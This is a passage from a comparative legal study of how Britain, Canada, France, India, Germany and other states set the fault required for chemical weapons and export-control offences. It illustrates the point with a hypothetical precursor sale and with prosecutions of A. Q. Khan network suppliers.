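He held that true crimes require full mens rea, as do offences whose text contains a word such as "knowingly" or "wilfully". Public welfare offences, such as pollution, normally allow the due diligence defence. Absolute liability applies only if the legislature made clear that guilt should follow from the act alone. In the *Motor Vehicle Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court held that combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates Canada's constitution. Every offence in the chemical weapons act can lead to prison, so none should impose absolute liability.

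| Conduct banned by the Canadian act | Probable class | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Making, keeping, transferring or using a chemical weapon, or assisting | Full mens rea | The prosecution must prove at least recklessness |
| Using a riot control agent as a method of warfare | Full mens rea | The same |
| Making or possessing a Schedule 1 chemical without authority | Due diligence, with some doubt | The accused must prove reasonable care |
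| Importing or exporting a listed chemical without a permit | Due diligence | The same |
| Failing to report or keep records | Due diligence | The same |
| Lying to inspectors, obstructing them or leaking confidential data | Full mens rea | The act says "knowingly" or "wilfully" |

A prosecutor could argue that even section 6 is only a due diligence offence. It is part of a regulatory statute, the same penalty clause covers record-keeping duties, and Parliament used "knowingly" elsewhere in the act when it wanted to require knowledge. The five-year maximum is also light for an offence involving a weapon of mass destruction, for which Australia and New Zealand provide life imprisonment.

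These arguments are unlikely to succeed. Few convictions carry more stigma than one for possessing a chemical weapon, and section 6 applies to everyone, whereas regulatory offences usually govern people who have chosen to enter a trade. *R v A.D.H.* (2013) also supports the defence. A woman gave birth in a shop toilet and left the baby there, believing it was dead. The child survived, and prosecutors charged her with abandoning it under a provision that did not clearly state the fault required. The Supreme Court held that Parliament is presumed to require subjective fault for true crimes, and upheld her acquittal.

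So the courier with a sealed drum of nerve agent is harder to convict in Canada than in Britain. A Canadian prosecutor would have to prove that the courier knew of the risk or deliberately avoided finding out, while in Britain the courier must prove that he had no reason for suspicion.

Canadian law is harsher than British law on some exporters. If a Canadian trader ships thiodiglycol without a permit because she misread the list, she faces up to five years in prison unless she proves that she took reasonable care. In Britain the same mistake could lead to a financial penalty but not to prison. Canada's reverse burden of proof would probably survive a constitutional challenge. In *R v Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed one for false advertising, which also carried up to five years in prison.

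Schedule 1 chemicals are the hardest case. Their licensing system looks regulatory, but making sarin without a licence is much worse than breaking a safety rule. A court might require full mens rea for someone outside the chemical industry and then struggle to explain why a company should be treated differently under the same statutory wording.

### France and Article 121-3

French law is clear about the fault required, even though the weapons statute contains no fault word. Article 2 of the law of 17 June 1998, which King quotes in translation, prohibits using, developing, producing, stockpiling, possessing, transferring or trading in chemical weapons. It also forbids anyone to "assist, encourage or induce" others to do any of these things.

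The standard comes from Article 121-3 of the Penal Code. The most serious offences (*crimes*) always require intention to commit them. Intermediate offences (*délits*) also require it, unless a statute provides that carelessness or deliberately endangering others is enough. For minor offences (*contraventions*), the prosecution does not normally need to prove fault, though an irresistible outside force is a defence.

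A trader is therefore guilty of assisting a weapons programme if she knew what her buyer planned, even if she only wanted the money, but not if she merely forgot to check his name. France's highest court took a similar approach in 2021, when it ruled on the cement company Lafarge, which was accused of paying armed groups, including Islamic State, to keep a Syrian factory running. The court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity need not share the perpetrators' purpose, as long as he knows they are committing or about to commit such crimes and his help makes the crimes easier. The case was about a different offence, but the same reasoning would suit a supplier of chemicals.

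German courts would treat a trader who suspects a weapons programme and accepts the risk as acting intentionally. French lawyers traditionally would not, and the French Penal Code deals with deliberate endangerment separately from intention. So although both countries require "intention" for a serious offence, the same trader could face a minimum of two years in prison in Germany and be acquitted in France. A French judge might narrow this difference by finding that a professional with so many warnings must have known.

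Intention requires much less for breaches of licensing rules. French courts have held since the 1990s that knowingly breaching a legal or regulatory requirement implies the intention that Article 121-3 demands. An exporter cannot defend herself by saying that she meant no harm. If she did not know about the requirement, Article 122-3 excuses her only when she shows that she could not have avoided her mistake about the law.

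Customs law is stricter still. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man at a Paris airport collected a locked trunk that turned out to contain ten kilograms of cannabis. An appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because there was reasonable doubt that he knew about them. But it upheld his conviction for smuggling, because the customs code presumed that a person in possession of prohibited goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the presumption of innocence, since the French courts had examined the evidence and left him a way to rebut the customs presumption.

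Salabiaku was in much the same position as the courier with the sealed drum. If the courier honestly did not know what was in the drum, Article 121-3 would protect him from a chemical weapons conviction, but it might not protect him from a customs charge.

The classification of the offence also affects whether French criminal law applies to French citizens who act abroad. King notes that it applies to any *crime* that a French national commits outside France. For a *délit*, the Penal Code requires that the conduct also be an offence in the other country. French courts may therefore be unable to try a French broker for a licensing breach in a country with a weak export law, though they could still try the broker for a serious weapons offence.

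### India's two lines of authority

The Government of India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000) also states no fault standard in its main prohibition, section 13, or in the matching penalty clause, section 40, which sets a prison term of one year to life. Sections 41 to 43 set the same range for certain dealings in listed chemicals, including any import or export that breaches India's trade policy, and also state no fault standard.

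In Britain and Canada, the seriousness of an offence helps judges decide whether Parliament meant to require a guilty mind. India's penalties give much less guidance, because the act sets the same range for using a chemical weapon and for disclosing confidential information from an inspection. The act also uses fault words inconsistently. Section 21 punishes a person who "wilfully" delays or obstructs an inspection, while section 45 also punishes delay or obstruction but omits that word.

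An Indian court would have to choose between two lines of Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s. The defendant in *State of Maharashtra v M. H. George* (1964) was a German citizen flying from Zurich to Manila with 34 kilograms of gold in his jacket. A few days before his plane stopped in Bombay, India had published a rule requiring passengers in transit to declare their gold on the aircraft's manifest. He had not heard of the rule and never left the plane. A majority of the Supreme Court held that he was guilty, because requiring guilty knowledge would frustrate Parliament's aim of stopping gold smuggling. The Court reduced his sentence to the time he had already served.

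The majority did leave some protection for people who do not know what they are carrying. It reasoned that if someone had slipped a packet of gold into a passenger's pocket, one could accept that the passenger had not "brought" the gold into India.

In *Nathulal v State of Madhya Pradesh* (1965), by contrast, the Supreme Court acquitted a grain dealer who had stored wheat without a licence. Nathulal had applied for one, paid the fee and honestly believed that officials would issue it. They had rejected his application but had not told him. Justice Subba Rao, who had dissented in *George*, held that a guilty mind is necessary unless a statute excludes it expressly or by necessary implication, and that a statute's public welfare purpose is not enough to exclude it.

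The two decisions can be reconciled. George was mistaken about the law, while Nathulal was mistaken about a fact, the outcome of his application. Gold smuggling also threatened the country's foreign reserves, unlike a late grain licence. But the judges also disagreed about when an offence requires fault. In *George* the statute's purpose alone could displace that requirement, whereas in *Nathulal* Parliament also had to indicate clearly that fault was unnecessary.

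If an exporter ships a listed chemical without the required licence, a prosecutor would cite *George*, which also concerned controlled goods crossing a border. The defence would cite *Nathulal* and the possibility of a life sentence. For the weapons offence itself, the defence could also cite *Kartar Singh v State of Punjab* (1994), which concerned an anti-terrorism act that defined abetment to include communicating or associating with people who were assisting terrorists. The Supreme Court read in a requirement that the accused knew, or had reason to believe, that those people were assisting terrorists. If judges read a similar requirement into the offence of assisting a chemical weapons programme, the careless trader could still be guilty, because "reason to believe" is a negligence standard.

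Even under *George*, a careful trader has some protection. India's general criminal code excuses a person who, through a mistake of fact, believes in good faith that the law justifies her act. The excuse also covers offences in other statutes, and the new code that took effect in July 2024 retains it. But good faith requires due care, and the accused must prove the excuse. At worst, then, the trader's position is close to what it would be under the British defence of ignorance.

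Section 48 expressly places a similar burden on company managers. If a company commits an offence, everyone in charge of its business is guilty too, unless they prove that the offence happened without their knowledge or that they used all due diligence to prevent it. Prosecutors need the government's approval for any case under the act, which may spare some innocent people a trial but leaves the decision to officials.

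India's second statute is clearer about fault. The Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act 2005 bans exporting goods or technology "knowing" that someone intends them for a weapon of mass destruction. It also bans knowingly brokering prohibited deals, and it protects carriers who transport goods without knowledge. But its core ban on making, possessing or transporting the weapons uses only the word "unlawfully". Where the two acts overlap, a prosecutor who cannot prove knowledge would have a reason to charge under the 2000 act, which doesn't state a fault requirement.

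### What silence costs

When a statute doesn't state a fault standard, the law is clearest where a code supplies a default. In France, a serious weapons offence requires intention, and Australia's Criminal Code sets default standards. In Canada, lawyers have to predict how a court will classify the offence, and in India they have to predict which precedent it will follow. That uncertainty may determine whether a chemical company accepts an order from an unfamiliar buyer. A cautious company will refuse some lawful sales, while a less scrupulous one can accept the order and argue about the standard later.

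Courts have few chances to settle such questions. Britain's Biological Weapons Act produced no conviction for forty years, and the first, Kuntal Patel's, did not test the standard for someone who acquires a toxin unknowingly. Prosecutors tend to choose defendants whose guilt is easy to prove, and those cases give no guidance about the courier who missed the warning signs, the person for whom the standard matters most.

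When a hard case arises, it can take years to resolve. The Sault Ste. Marie case concerned pollution that began in 1972. Four courts heard it before it reached the Supreme Court, which in 1978 ordered a new trial under the standard announced in the same judgment. A person accused of a weapons offence might spend that time in custody without knowing what the prosecution had to prove.

King points out that copying a treaty's prohibitions into national law as they stand prevents any discrepancy between what the convention bans and what the statute bans. A legislature can do this and still specify the fault required. New Zealand's parliament copied the prohibitions almost word for word and put "intentionally or recklessly" in front of them.

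A legislature can also correct a court's interpretation by amending the statute. Two years after *Nathulal*, India's parliament amended the law on essential goods to punish anyone who broke it "knowingly, intentionally or otherwise". In 1974 it replaced those words with a presumption of guilty intent that the accused could rebut. Grain dealers were in court often enough to make the problem obvious, but a legislature could wait decades for a court to interpret its chemical weapons statute.

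## One shipment under eight national laws

Suppose four managers of chemical companies each sell a drum of thiodiglycol, a dye solvent and mustard gas precursor, to a customer abroad who makes mustard gas from it. Each company has the export licence it needs, so only the weapons offences matter. The managers differ in their state of mind at the time of the sale.

The knowing manager has heard from the customer what the drum is for and cares only about the price. The suspicious manager thinks the customer may be running a weapons programme but ships the drum without asking any questions. The careless manager assumes the solvent is for textiles because he has not opened his sales staff's emails warning that the customer has no dyeing plant and wants the labels removed. The deceived manager checks everything, but the customer's forged papers would fool any reasonable person.

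No court in any of the eight states seems to have ruled on what the seller of a precursor must have known or suspected under that state's chemical weapons statute. The best-known conviction of such a supplier, that of Frans van Anraat in a Dutch court, was under a law on wartime crimes. The outcomes below are therefore all predictions from the statutes and general criminal law. An asterisk marks those that a court could plausibly reject.

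| State | Knowing | Suspicious | Careless | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Guilty | Probably guilty* | Not guilty, if he assumed a peaceful use* | Not guilty |
| United States | Guilty | Not guilty, unless wilfully blind | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Germany | Guilty | Guilty, if he accepted the risk | Guilty of a lesser offence, if grossly negligent | Not guilty |
| Australia | Guilty | Disputed* | Not guilty | Not guilty |
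| New Zealand | Guilty | Guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Canada | Guilty | Probably guilty* | Probably not guilty* | Not guilty |
| France | Guilty | Probably not guilty* | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| India | Guilty | Probably guilty* | Uncertain* | Not guilty, if he proves good faith and due care* |

The next table gives the offence each manager would face, who must prove the state of mind, and the maximum prison sentence.

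| State | Offence | Who must prove the state of mind | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Taking part in the transfer of a chemical weapon | Prosecution for the purpose of the sale*; accused for the defence of ignorance | Life |
| United States | Transferring a chemical weapon, or helping someone make one | Prosecution | Any term of years; death or life if someone dies |
| Germany | Furthering the production of a chemical weapon | Prosecution | 15 years; 3 for gross negligence |
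| Australia | Transfer, or assisting a forbidden activity | Prosecution | Life |
| New Zealand | Transfer, or assisting a forbidden activity | Prosecution | Life |
| Canada | Transfer, or assisting a forbidden activity | Probably the prosecution* | 5 years |
| France | Assisting the production of a chemical weapon | Prosecution | 15 years or more, as for any *crime* |
| India | Transfer, or assisting a forbidden activity | Probably the prosecution*; accused for a mistake in good faith | Life |

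Bauer found that courts in export control cases usually impose sentences much shorter than the maximum. She also found that prosecutors use many different laws against weapons-related trade. For example, one Swedish ruling in 1998 concerned only falsified documents. A manager not guilty of a weapons offence may therefore still be guilty of another offence, such as lying in a licence application.

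### Where the outcomes differ

All eight states would convict the knowing manager and acquit the deceived one, so the disagreement is about the two in between.

The suspicious manager meets New Zealand's recklessness standard and could get a life sentence there. A Canadian court would probably convict him too, but an American jury should acquit him unless he was wilfully blind. In Australia, the result depends on how much of the offence the word "intentionally" covers.

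Germany and France both require intention for the main offence, but German courts count accepting the risk as intention and French courts traditionally do not. Bauer notes that EU states also interpret aiding and abetting differently, which matters for suppliers because their crime is usually helping someone else.

Of the eight countries, only Germany would clearly punish the careless manager for a weapons offence, provided the prosecution proves that ignoring the emails was gross negligence. In India he could be guilty if the court required only "reason to believe", as the Supreme Court did in a case about assisting terrorists.

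The British result is surprising, given how harshly the same statute treats a courier with a sealed drum. The careless manager assumed that the customer would dye cloth, so under the British definition he did not transfer a chemical weapon. The jury could use the unread emails only as a reason to doubt his account.

### The fault word, the burden of proof and the object of the fault

Two statutes can differ in the fault word they use, in who must prove the fault, and in which fact the fault must relate to. These differences are easy to confuse.

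The laws of New Zealand and the United States differ mainly in the level of fault they require. In both countries the prosecution must prove the manager's state of mind about his customer's plans. New Zealand's statute includes "recklessly", while the US statute includes only "knowingly", so a manager who merely suspects the plans is guilty in New Zealand but usually not in the United States.

The burden of proof matters for a manager who signs a stack of orders without thinking about what any customer will do with the goods. On a literal reading of the British act, he had no peaceful intention, so he would need the defence of ignorance, which requires him to prove that he had no reason to suspect anything. A German prosecutor would have to prove that he was grossly negligent. Both cases would depend on how careful he was, but if the evidence were evenly balanced, he would be convicted in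 Britain and acquitted in Germany.

The object of the fault is whatever fact the accused must have known, suspected or overlooked. All four managers know that the drum contains thiodiglycol, but only one knows that the customer will make mustard gas. A law against "knowingly" exporting thiodiglycol without a licence could cover all four if they had no licence. The American weapons offence also uses "knowingly", but it covers only the manager who knows the customer's plan and anyone who is wilfully blind to it. Comparing only the fault words would miss this difference.

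Under Britain's 1998 statute on anti-personnel mines, a person accused of transferring a mine component has a defence if he proves that nobody proposed to use it in a mine, or that he had no reason to suspect such a proposal. This defence concerns another person's plan, whereas the chemical weapons act requires the accused to prove that he had no reason to suspect that the object "was a chemical weapon". That test suits someone who did not know what was in a sealed drum better than someone who supplied an ordinary solvent, which may become part of a weapon only because of what the customer intends.

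For biological weapons, it is also uncertain what the fault must relate to. Krasny (2024), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, reads the treaty's phrase "no justification" as referring to intent, which would require the prosecution to prove what the accused meant to do. He warns that this is hard without evidence of conduct such as searching the deep web for pathogens. But Congress used similar words to create an offence that requires no proof of a plan.

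*The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, also treats the convention's definition as intent-based. It says this approach keeps the treaty applicable to new technologies, but that states can disagree about when an agent counts as a weapon. National courts could disagree for the same reason, even if their statutes all copied the treaty's words.

### Why the laws diverge

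Default rules of criminal law seem to explain more of the differences between the eight countries than copying or sentence severity does. Within a single country, the fault standard depends largely on whether the legislature was creating a weapons crime or enforcing a licensing system.

Canada, France and India all enacted their main chemical weapons prohibition without specifying a fault standard. The suspicious manager is probably guilty in Canada and probably not guilty in France because the two countries' general rules of criminal law differ. In India, the precedents conflict. Australia and New Zealand come closest to a natural experiment. Their acts originally used the same phrase, "intentionally or recklessly", and diverged when Australia adapted its act to its new Criminal Code.

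Default rules matter less where a legislature has made its own choice. Under Germany's default rule, carelessness would not have been punishable, but parliament chose to punish gross negligence. Britain put the burden of proving ignorance on the accused, though no default rule required it to.

Copied fault language is easiest to trace in Britain. The defence that a person "neither knew nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" closely follows a 1971 drugs statute. Parliament used this defence in its statutes on chemical weapons in 1996, landmines in 1998 and cluster munitions in 2010. The accused must "prove" the defence under the first two weapons statutes but "show" it under the third. The change may indicate a lighter burden on the accused, but the wording alone does not establish that.

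The UK Government's *Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* extends the chemical weapons offence to territories such as Bermuda and the Turks and Caicos Islands. It keeps the life sentence and still requires the accused to prove ignorance. A person who discovers that he has a chemical weapon must report it to the governor or a police officer, rather than to a minister or constable. The drafters may have carried over the old wording without reconsidering it, although *Lambert* and the lighter burden for nuclear weapons both dated from 2001.

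Under the British offence of using a chemical weapon, a chemical does not count as a weapon if the person uses it "only for permitted purposes". The order's version also omits "only", apparently by accident, since the order keeps the word in its general definition of a chemical weapon. A defendant who had used a chemical for both a permitted and a forbidden purpose could still try to rely on the omission.

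Hong Kong's Legislative Council had the text of Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* among its papers for the 2001–02 session, so its members could have used the act as a model. Its presence there does not show that they adopted the British defence.

Copying explains similarities better than differences, but it can produce a difference when one state later changes the shared text, as Australia did after New Zealand had adopted its wording. It can also preserve a rule after the law around it has changed, as seems to have happened in the British territories.

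The severity of the sentence does not explain the differences between countries well. If heavier sentences required more proof of fault, Canada, with its five-year maximum, should have the lowest standard in the table. But a Canadian court would probably require at least recklessness, the same minimum that New Zealand sets for a crime with a life sentence. Britain imposes a life sentence for both chemical and nuclear weapons offences, yet puts a heavier burden on a person accused of the chemical offence.

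Severity has more influence within a legal system than between systems. For example, common-law courts presume that serious offences require a guilty mind, and Germany sets lower sentences for carelessness.

Suppose instead that the company had no export licence because the manager misread the control list. In Canada, unless he proves that he took reasonable care, he faces up to five years in prison under the chemical weapons act and up to ten under the Export and Import Permits Act, even though the careless manager in the original example probably committed no weapons offence there. New Zealand would probably apply a similar rule, with a maximum sentence of one year. Britain and the United States can impose financial penalties without proof of fault, and Germany can impose an administrative fine for negligence. All five states accept a lower fault standard for a licensing breach than for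 their main weapons offence.

The pattern reverses for licensing crimes that carry prison sentences in Britain and the United States. Britain requires intent to evade and the United States requires wilfulness. Both standards are higher than those for the countries' chemical weapons offences, probably because licensing rules are so technical. India's chemical weapons act follows neither pattern, because it treats weapons offences and unlicensed exports alike.

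All four explanations come from a comparison of eight states that differ in many other ways, so the evidence for them is suggestive at best. Official reasons for a law, such as those the German government published in 1994, are better evidence of what a legislature intended.

### What the surveys measured

Two projects have compared national laws on biological weapons across many more countries. *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention* (Barry de Vries, 2023) assessed the penal laws that states had adopted and found a clear increase in such laws over the previous 18 years, which coincided with the adoption of Resolution 1540 in 2004. It also found a divergence between laws that cover biological weapons in general and those that treat them as a form of terrorism.

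This distinction could affect fault. Terrorism offences often require a terrorist purpose, so a supplier who knows that his customer is making a weapon but wants only the money might be guilty under a general weapons law but not under a terrorism law. The two categories can overlap. The main US biological weapons offence comes from the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989, but it does not require a terrorist purpose. According to the notes in the U.S. Code (2013), one of the act's purposes was to implement the convention. De Vries's abstract reports no findings on fault standards, so it cannot support a count of them.

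The second project is a public database of national measures under the Biological Weapons Convention. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) built it with VERTIC, a London non-profit that helps states draft laws to implement treaties. They introduced it at an online event in May 2023. According to UNIDIR's *Soft Launch of the Biological Weapons Convention National Implementation Measures Database* (2023), the database is meant to help states understand one another's approaches and identify gaps.

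*Export Controls over Biological Weapons-Related Materials in Africa* (Drobysz and Walsh, 2024) reported that the database had profiles of 103 countries by June 2024, and analysed the 25 completed African profiles. Eighty percent of these states licensed or otherwise controlled exports of relevant items, 38 percent had a control list, and 8 percent required end-user certificates. Many of the controls were in health or environmental laws, which covered only some of the relevant items and often were not specifically aimed at preventing weapons proliferation.

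The export headings that Drobysz and Walsh describe include licensing, control lists, end-user certificates and duties on carriers, but not fault. They found that laws written specifically for the convention often focus on criminal provisions. A researcher could use the database to find those provisions and check them for fault standards, which the published figures do not cover.

Other VERTIC tools could help. The templates in its *Legislative Analysis Tools* list 137 measures for implementing the biological convention and 163 for the chemical one. Its tracker of cases involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials covers the facts, the national law and the outcome of each case, according to *About the database*. The description does not list the accused's state of mind separately, though a reader could sometimes infer it from the facts.

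Neither de Vries's reported findings nor the database's published figures include a worldwide count of fault standards. The eight states in the table make up about 5 percent of those with at least a partial law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. They are also unrepresentative, since six have legal systems rooted in English common law and none is in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Their laws show that states treat the suspicious manager differently, but not how many states would convict him, whether most require knowledge, or whether Germany's approach to carelessness is rare.

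A proper count would have to record the fault word, the burden of proof and the object of the fault for each offence. Researchers would also need to read each country's general criminal law, because a statute without a fault word may require intention in one country and only recklessness in another. Sending governments a questionnaire would be quicker but less reliable. The OPCW (2022) found that some states' reports on their own chemical weapons laws differed from their earlier reports, largely because of poor institutional record-keeping. Its staff had to review the legal texts with those states to correct the answers.

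## Whether suppliers and prosecutors choose states by their law

A manager who suspects that his customer runs a chemical weapons programme, and ships the solvent without asking, could get a life sentence in New Zealand. A French court would probably acquit him of the weapons offence. A supplier who knew this might operate from France, and a prosecutor might prefer a trial in New Zealand. Either would be forum shopping, which means choosing a state for its favourable law.

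The network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, is a good test of whether suppliers choose states by their law, because its members worked in several countries at once and some were prosecuted. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, estimate that it had more than 50 key people and supplied the nuclear programmes of Libya, North Korea and Iran. It was building Libya a plant of gas centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb.

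Investigators broke up the network in 2003 and early 2004, shortly before the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. Its members therefore chose where to work before any rule required every state to control exports. Many more countries have export laws now, so the case is only a partial guide to how suppliers behave today.

### Malaysia

Khan's middleman, Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, was a Sri Lankan businessman living in Malaysia. He ordered centrifuge parts from SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering firm, and in October 2003 officials seized some of them from a German ship bound for Libya. SCOPE said it had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

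No court tested that claim. Albright and Rietz report that Malaysia did not prosecute the directors or employees of SCOPE or its parent company. It did not charge Tahir either, but held him for four years under an internal security law that let a minister detain people without trial, so nobody had to prove what Tahir knew. The evidence against him was strong, since he had admitted acting as Khan's middleman, according to Arms Control Today's *Germany Convicts Khan Associate*.

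Malaysia had no comprehensive export control law in 2003, because it did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010. If SCOPE had been tried under such a law, the fault standard could have decided the verdict. A law that punished only knowing exports would have given the firm a complete defence unless prosecutors disproved its story. Under a strict liability rule like Britain's, the story would have been no defence.

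### South Africa

Gerhard Wisser, a German citizen living in South Africa, ran a company there called Krisch Engineering. In September 2007 he pleaded guilty to seven counts, according to South Africa's National Prosecuting Authority (2007). He admitted making systems for the Libyan centrifuge plant, trying to export them, and importing and exporting a flow-forming machine, which can shape centrifuge rotors. He also admitted making and exporting three autoclaves (pressure vessels) for Pakistan's programme in the 1990s, and forging order forms to obtain vacuum equipment from the German company Leybold Heraeus.

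The court gave him suspended prison terms totalling 18 years, along with three years of correctional supervision, which offenders serve outside prison. It also confiscated €2.8 million and 6 million rand.

Wisser was convicted under South Africa's non-proliferation act of 1993 and its Nuclear Energy Act of 1999, according to the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Conviction of Mr G Wisser for contraventions of nuclear control regulations* (2007). Because he pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide what fault these statutes require. South African judges presume that a statutory offence requires some fault, and they have sometimes set a high standard. In *S v De Blom* (1977), an appeal court overturned a traveller's conviction for taking jewellery abroad without permission, because she might not have known that she needed it. Requiring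 such knowledge resembles the wilfulness standard in US export law.

Even a wilfulness standard would not have helped Wisser, because someone who forges order forms is probably hiding something he knows to be illegal. According to a U.S. Embassy Pretoria cable, *AQ Khan Trial* (2007), he also acknowledged working with Khan, Tahir and the German engineer Gotthard Lerch. Prosecutors dropped the charges against his company as redundant.

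Krisch's design director, Daniel Geiges, maintained his innocence at first but later admitted five charges. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that he received a 13-year suspended sentence. He was 69 and gravely ill with cancer.

### Germany

Lerch had once headed Leybold's vacuum division. German prosecutors charged him under the War Weapons Control Act and the Foreign Trade Act, and in October 2008 a court in Stuttgart sentenced him to five and a half years after a plea bargain. He admitted helping design and produce the pipe systems that Wisser's company was building for Libya, according to another cable, U.S. Consulate Frankfurt's *A.Q. Khan Associate Lerch Avoids Jail Time in Deal* (2008).

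He also had to pay €3.5 million, roughly what the network had paid him. But he had already spent 22 months in custody, and the judge cut another year from his sentence because the case had gone on too long. He was expected to spend the rest on probation.

News reports differ on what the German engineer knew. According to Arms Control Today, the German government could not substantiate that he was knowingly involved in Libya's nuclear weapons programme. But The Jerusalem Post's *German engineer guilty of helping Libya with nukes* reported that the judge found he had supplied the equipment knowing that Libya was trying to build nuclear weapons.

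German law may explain how both reports could be accurate. Dolus eventualis is enough under the War Weapons Control Act, so if Lerch thought his pipes might be for a bomb and accepted that, he was guilty even if nobody could prove he had been told. Because of the plea bargain, prosecutors never had to test this in a full trial.

As part of the deal, prosecutors dropped an allegation that Lerch had built and supplied the centrifuge system itself, according to DW's *Nuclear Advice* (2008). The prosecutor also said that Lerch had not been a member of Khan's network, which mattered because gang membership raises the sentence for a nuclear weapons offence.

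An earlier trial had collapsed in 2006. DW attributes the collapse to Swiss authorities shredding bomb plans, but the Swiss government did not order its files destroyed until 2007. Mail & Guardian's *Progress in Wisser nuke trial* (2007) more plausibly attributes it to the defence's objection to the admissibility of evidence.

### Switzerland

Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer, had dealt with Khan since the 1970s and brought his sons Urs and Marco into the business. In September 2012 all three pleaded guilty under Switzerland's War Matériel Act. They admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's nuclear weapons effort until June 2003 and had known its purpose as early as 1998 or 1999.

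Their admission went further than the law required, because Swiss law, like German law, counts dolus eventualis as intention.

The family had also worked for the CIA, which signed a contract with them in June 2003 through a front company. The judges refused to treat this as an important mitigating circumstance because they thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly for money and from fear of the consequences. The family had received about 25.6 million Swiss francs, most of it from Tahir.

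The sentences for Urs and Marco matched the time they had already spent in custody, which was more than four years for Urs. Friedrich received probation. The presiding judge thought the penalties were as low as they could be, but the court accepted the deal because a full trial might have collapsed. The government had destroyed about 900,000 files under US pressure, and prosecutors had rebuilt their case from copies that officials had overlooked.

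### The Netherlands

Henk Slebos, a Dutch trader, had known Khan since they were students. Bauer recounts that Slebos exported goods to Pakistan for more than 20 years, some directly and some through other countries, without ever applying for a licence. A Dutch court convicted him in the 1980s and sentenced him to six months in prison, but he continued exporting afterwards.

A second investigation, begun in 2001, led to a 12-month sentence, half of it suspended, and a €100,000 fine. In 2009 an appeal court raised these to 18 months, eight of them suspended, and €135,000. Investigators had struggled with inexperience, several changes of prosecutor, and gaps in the law, which did not yet cover brokering.

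Dutch prosecutors usually bring such cases under the Economic Offences Act, which makes an unlicensed export a crime if the exporter acted intentionally and a lesser offence if intent is not proved. Dutch courts do not require that the exporter knew he was breaking the law, so the standard is stricter than American wilfulness. Slebos's state of mind was also easier to prove than most defendants', because he had an earlier conviction and had visited Khan.

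### What drew the network to each country

If members of the network had chosen countries based on those countries' laws, they would likely have avoided the ones with strict rules, but they did not do so consistently. The table includes the United Arab Emirates, where Tahir ran a trading company in Dubai.

| Country | Export law while the network was active | What the network had there |
|---|---|---|
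| Malaysia | No comprehensive law until 2010 | Tahir's home and a capable factory |
| United Arab Emirates | No comprehensive law until 2007 | Tahir's company, a major port and a free trade zone |
| South Africa | Non-proliferation act of 1993 | Wisser's engineering firm |
| Germany | Licence duties, with prison for some negligent breaches | Leybold's equipment and Lerch's contacts |
| Switzerland | War Matériel Act, with prison for helping to make nuclear weapons | The Tinner family business |
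| Netherlands | Licence duties, with liability even without intention | Slebos's trading business |

Personal connections and technical skill explain all six choices. The lack of an export law can explain only the choices of Malaysia and the Emirates, which both had other attractions. Dubai's port would have been useful to the network even if the Emirates had controlled exports, so the choice of Dubai is not evidence of how much the missing law mattered. Wisser's past work also made South Africa useful. He had been involved in government contracts there by 1984, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *South African Documents*.

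Weak enforcement probably mattered too. Slebos was subject to a strict fault standard, but the state seldom applied it to him. His first conviction brought a six-month sentence and a modest fine, and he went back to the trade, evidently thinking it worth the risk.

None of these accounts describes a member of the network comparing fault standards. Members may have had little reason to, because a manager who knows what his customer is making would be guilty under all eight national laws compared earlier. A supplier like Slebos therefore gains little from moving to a state that requires knowledge, unless he can hide what he knows.

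A lenient standard could still help a network through the ordinary firms it buys from. If a state punishes only knowing exports, a factory owner has little legal reason to ask what an odd order is for. A buyer like Tahir would prefer such a factory to one whose owner risks prison for carelessness. SCOPE may be an example, but Malaysia had no comprehensive law, so its fault standard cannot have attracted Tahir.

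### Gyrocompasses through Malta and Norway

The case of the British trader who went to prison for exporting gyrocompasses to Iran is clearer evidence that routes can depend on law. Gyrocompasses have uses in missiles and civilian ships. In 2006, while he was waiting for official advice about exporting some to Azerbaijan, the trader sent several to a company in Malta, according to Bauer. He needed no licence for that because Britain and Malta were both in the EU's common market. The Maltese company then tried to export them to Iran.

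A Maltese customs officer who had just been trained to recognise such goods found the shipment suspicious and inspected it. The Maltese authorities refused a licence, and the gyrocompasses went back to Britain. The trader sold some to the manufacturer and sent two to Iran through Norway, which is outside the EU. British investigators stopped the rest when they visited his office, where they found evidence of six earlier unlicensed exports to Iran through Malta.

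The court sent him to prison and made a confiscation order for £432,970. A Norwegian court or prosecutor fined the shipping agent there one million kroner for a false transit declaration.

The trader seems to have used Malta because goods could reach it without a licence, and perhaps because he expected less scrutiny there. Malta's fault standard was probably not a reason, since the same EU regulation applied in Malta and Britain, and he remained liable in Britain, where prosecutors charged him with four export offences. His return to Iran through Norway after the refusal was also strong evidence that he intended to evade the controls.

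Bauer writes that analysts assume proliferators look for weak states, but that this is "difficult to prove". She thinks suppliers may target an EU state that seems not to detect or prosecute breaches. She also points out that suppliers use the countries with the best ports, airports and trade facilities, which often have developed legal systems.

Court cases are poor evidence of whether suppliers choose states by their law, because they include only suppliers who were caught. A state with weak enforcement will have few cases even if many suppliers use it. Better evidence would be messages in which suppliers discuss a country's law, or a change in trade routes soon after a legislature changed its fault standard. Germany's 2013 reform, which turned most negligent export breaches into administrative offences, would be a good case to study. But if recorded breaches rose afterwards, a researcher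 would have to rule out better detection as the cause.

### "Appropriate" penalties under Resolution 1540

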